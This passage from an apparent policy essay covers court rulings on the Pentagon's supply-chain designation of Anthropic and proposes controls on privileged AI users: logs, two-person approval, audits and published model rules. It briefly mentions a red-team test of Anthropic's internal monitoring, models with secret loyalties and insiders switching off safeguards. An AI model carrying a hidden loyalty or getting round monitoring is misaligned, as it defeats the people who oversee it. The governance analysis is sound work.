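Courts have so far ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected the label issued under a statute on sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and she issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers risks from "any person",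 so the majority did not require hostile intent.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. The judges agreed that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before acting, but called this a harmless error. They also disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive, finding that the FASCSA label came from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law does require malicious intent.

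On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

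For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from work on its contracts. Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

The government is right that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations, but it could have avoided that by buying from a developer whose terms it accepted. The FASCSA designation goes further, because it costs Anthropic business with other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to build systems that refuse fewer requests.

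Soldiers can help prevent a coup by refusing unlawful orders. If AI replaces them, its ability to refuse may be the only remaining substitute. Yet the appeals court accepted that a model's refusals can make it a security risk. A model could in principle refuse only clearly illegal orders, but somebody has to decide which orders those are, and neither the company nor the department that gives the orders is a good final judge. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply whichever company supplies the model, leaving the company and the department much less to dispute in a contract.

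### Six controls on privileged users

A log of privileged use would record who ran a model with its safeguards off, who authorised it, what the task was and how much computing power it used. Staff shouldn't be able to edit their own entries, so someone outside their team needs to keep a copy. The company's security staff would check the log day to day, and a regulator with the right powers could demand to see it. Logs are useless if nobody reads them, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only when it reviewed old runs weeks later. Logs also work badly if the security team reports to the person under suspicion.

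Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one person, which is why two officers in an American nuclear missile crew must act together to carry out a launch order. A developer could require two people to approve switching off a model's safeguards, copying its weights or changing how it is trained to behave. Software can enforce this by keeping the function locked until both have approved, and a regulator could test the lock by trying to use the function with only one approval. The rule will fail if both people answer to the same executive or approve everything without looking. At least one should come from another part of the company and have legal protection against dismissal for refusing. Both people could still join a conspiracy, but it would be harder to keep secret.

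Outside auditors can check whether the first two controls exist in practice. Illinois's SB 315 would require audits, while the White House accord relies on the companies' promises. Even a short inspection can be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic had agreed to the test, and a company with something to hide might not agree. An auditor may also depend on the company for its fee or have too little access. The experiment with four teams suggests that an auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs the weights and training data.

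When a developer publishes its rules on model behaviour, outsiders can see whom a model should obey and what it should refuse. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Employees and journalists can compare the model's behaviour with the published rules, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully follow it, which leaves a gap where insiders have the most freedom. A law could require developers to publish the rules for internal models too, or at least show them to an auditor.

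The legislature would have to set limits on government use, and courts and independent inspectors would have to enforce them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that government AI systems follow the law instead of the wishes of individual officials. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one model with a secret loyalty would not control all of them. Excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, which works against this. The greatest weakness of such limits is secrecy. Inspectors can't investigate a classified programme they don't know about, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that judges may defer to the executive when it cites national security.

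Wider access reduces the insiders' advantage. A developer could admit more university researchers and smaller firms to its trusted access programme, and a law could require it to publish its criteria and hear appeals. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no single group has them alone. But each new user adds to the risk of a leak, as the reported use of Mythos Preview by a Discord group suggests. And a researcher with an ordinary account still can't match a company that runs thousands of copies of the model on its own computers.

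Giving a few strong institutions access would probably do more to balance power than opening thousands of individual accounts, and it would add less risk of misuse. Parliament's technical staff, for example, could examine a capability that the executive already uses. Smaller security firms also need access, but to compete with the firms that already have it.

Logs and two-person approval are the easiest measures to require soon. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, don't reveal trade secrets to the public, and would also have helped with several of the accidents of 2026.

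### Whether general rules concentrate power too

Critics of general AI regulation say that it entrenches large companies, because small ones have to spend a larger share of their money on lawyers and paperwork. The best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites before and after that date. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook, so concentration among the outside companies rose by 17%.

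That only partly supports the critics. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. The websites were also choosing which suppliers to drop, which differs from a small company going bankrupt over its own compliance costs. The government's study of American banks is closer evidence, because the smallest banks in it spent about twice as large a share of their budgets on financial-crime rules as the largest.

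The argument is therefore reasonable for laws that cover ordinary businesses, like Colorado's original one, but much weaker for laws aimed at frontier developers. SB 53's revenue threshold, for example, spares the typical start-up its heaviest duties. New companies are kept away from the frontier mainly by the cost of chips and electricity, which runs to billions of dollars, and compliance adds very little to that. Large developers could still gain if they wrote the technical standards to suit themselves, and a legislature should watch for that when it lets industry draft them.

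The approaches concentrate power in different people:

| Arrangement | Who gains power | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approves users | The developer's leaders and the organisations they admit | Published criteria, appeals and outside audits |
| The government approves users | Officials, and the companies they favour | Criteria in law, written reasons and review by a court |
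| A general law covers every business that uses AI | Large companies, which can spread the cost | Exemptions or simpler duties for small ones |
| A general law covers only the largest developers | Regulators, if they can suspend a model | Time limits and a quick hearing |
| Developers publish the weights | Outsiders, though owners of large data centres can run more copies | Defences against misuse, since nobody can withdraw the model |

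Access control affects who holds the strongest systems more directly than a general law does, because it deliberately makes access exclusive, while a general law usually changes only who can afford to compete. The difference grows when the government picks the users, because it can reward friendly companies and punish critics. The unpublished federal framework offers no visible protection against that.

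Leaving dangerous capabilities unrestricted would give criminals access to them too. But a rule about customers can't restrain the people who administer it, so a law that restricts a capability should also impose duties on those who keep access to it, including the government.
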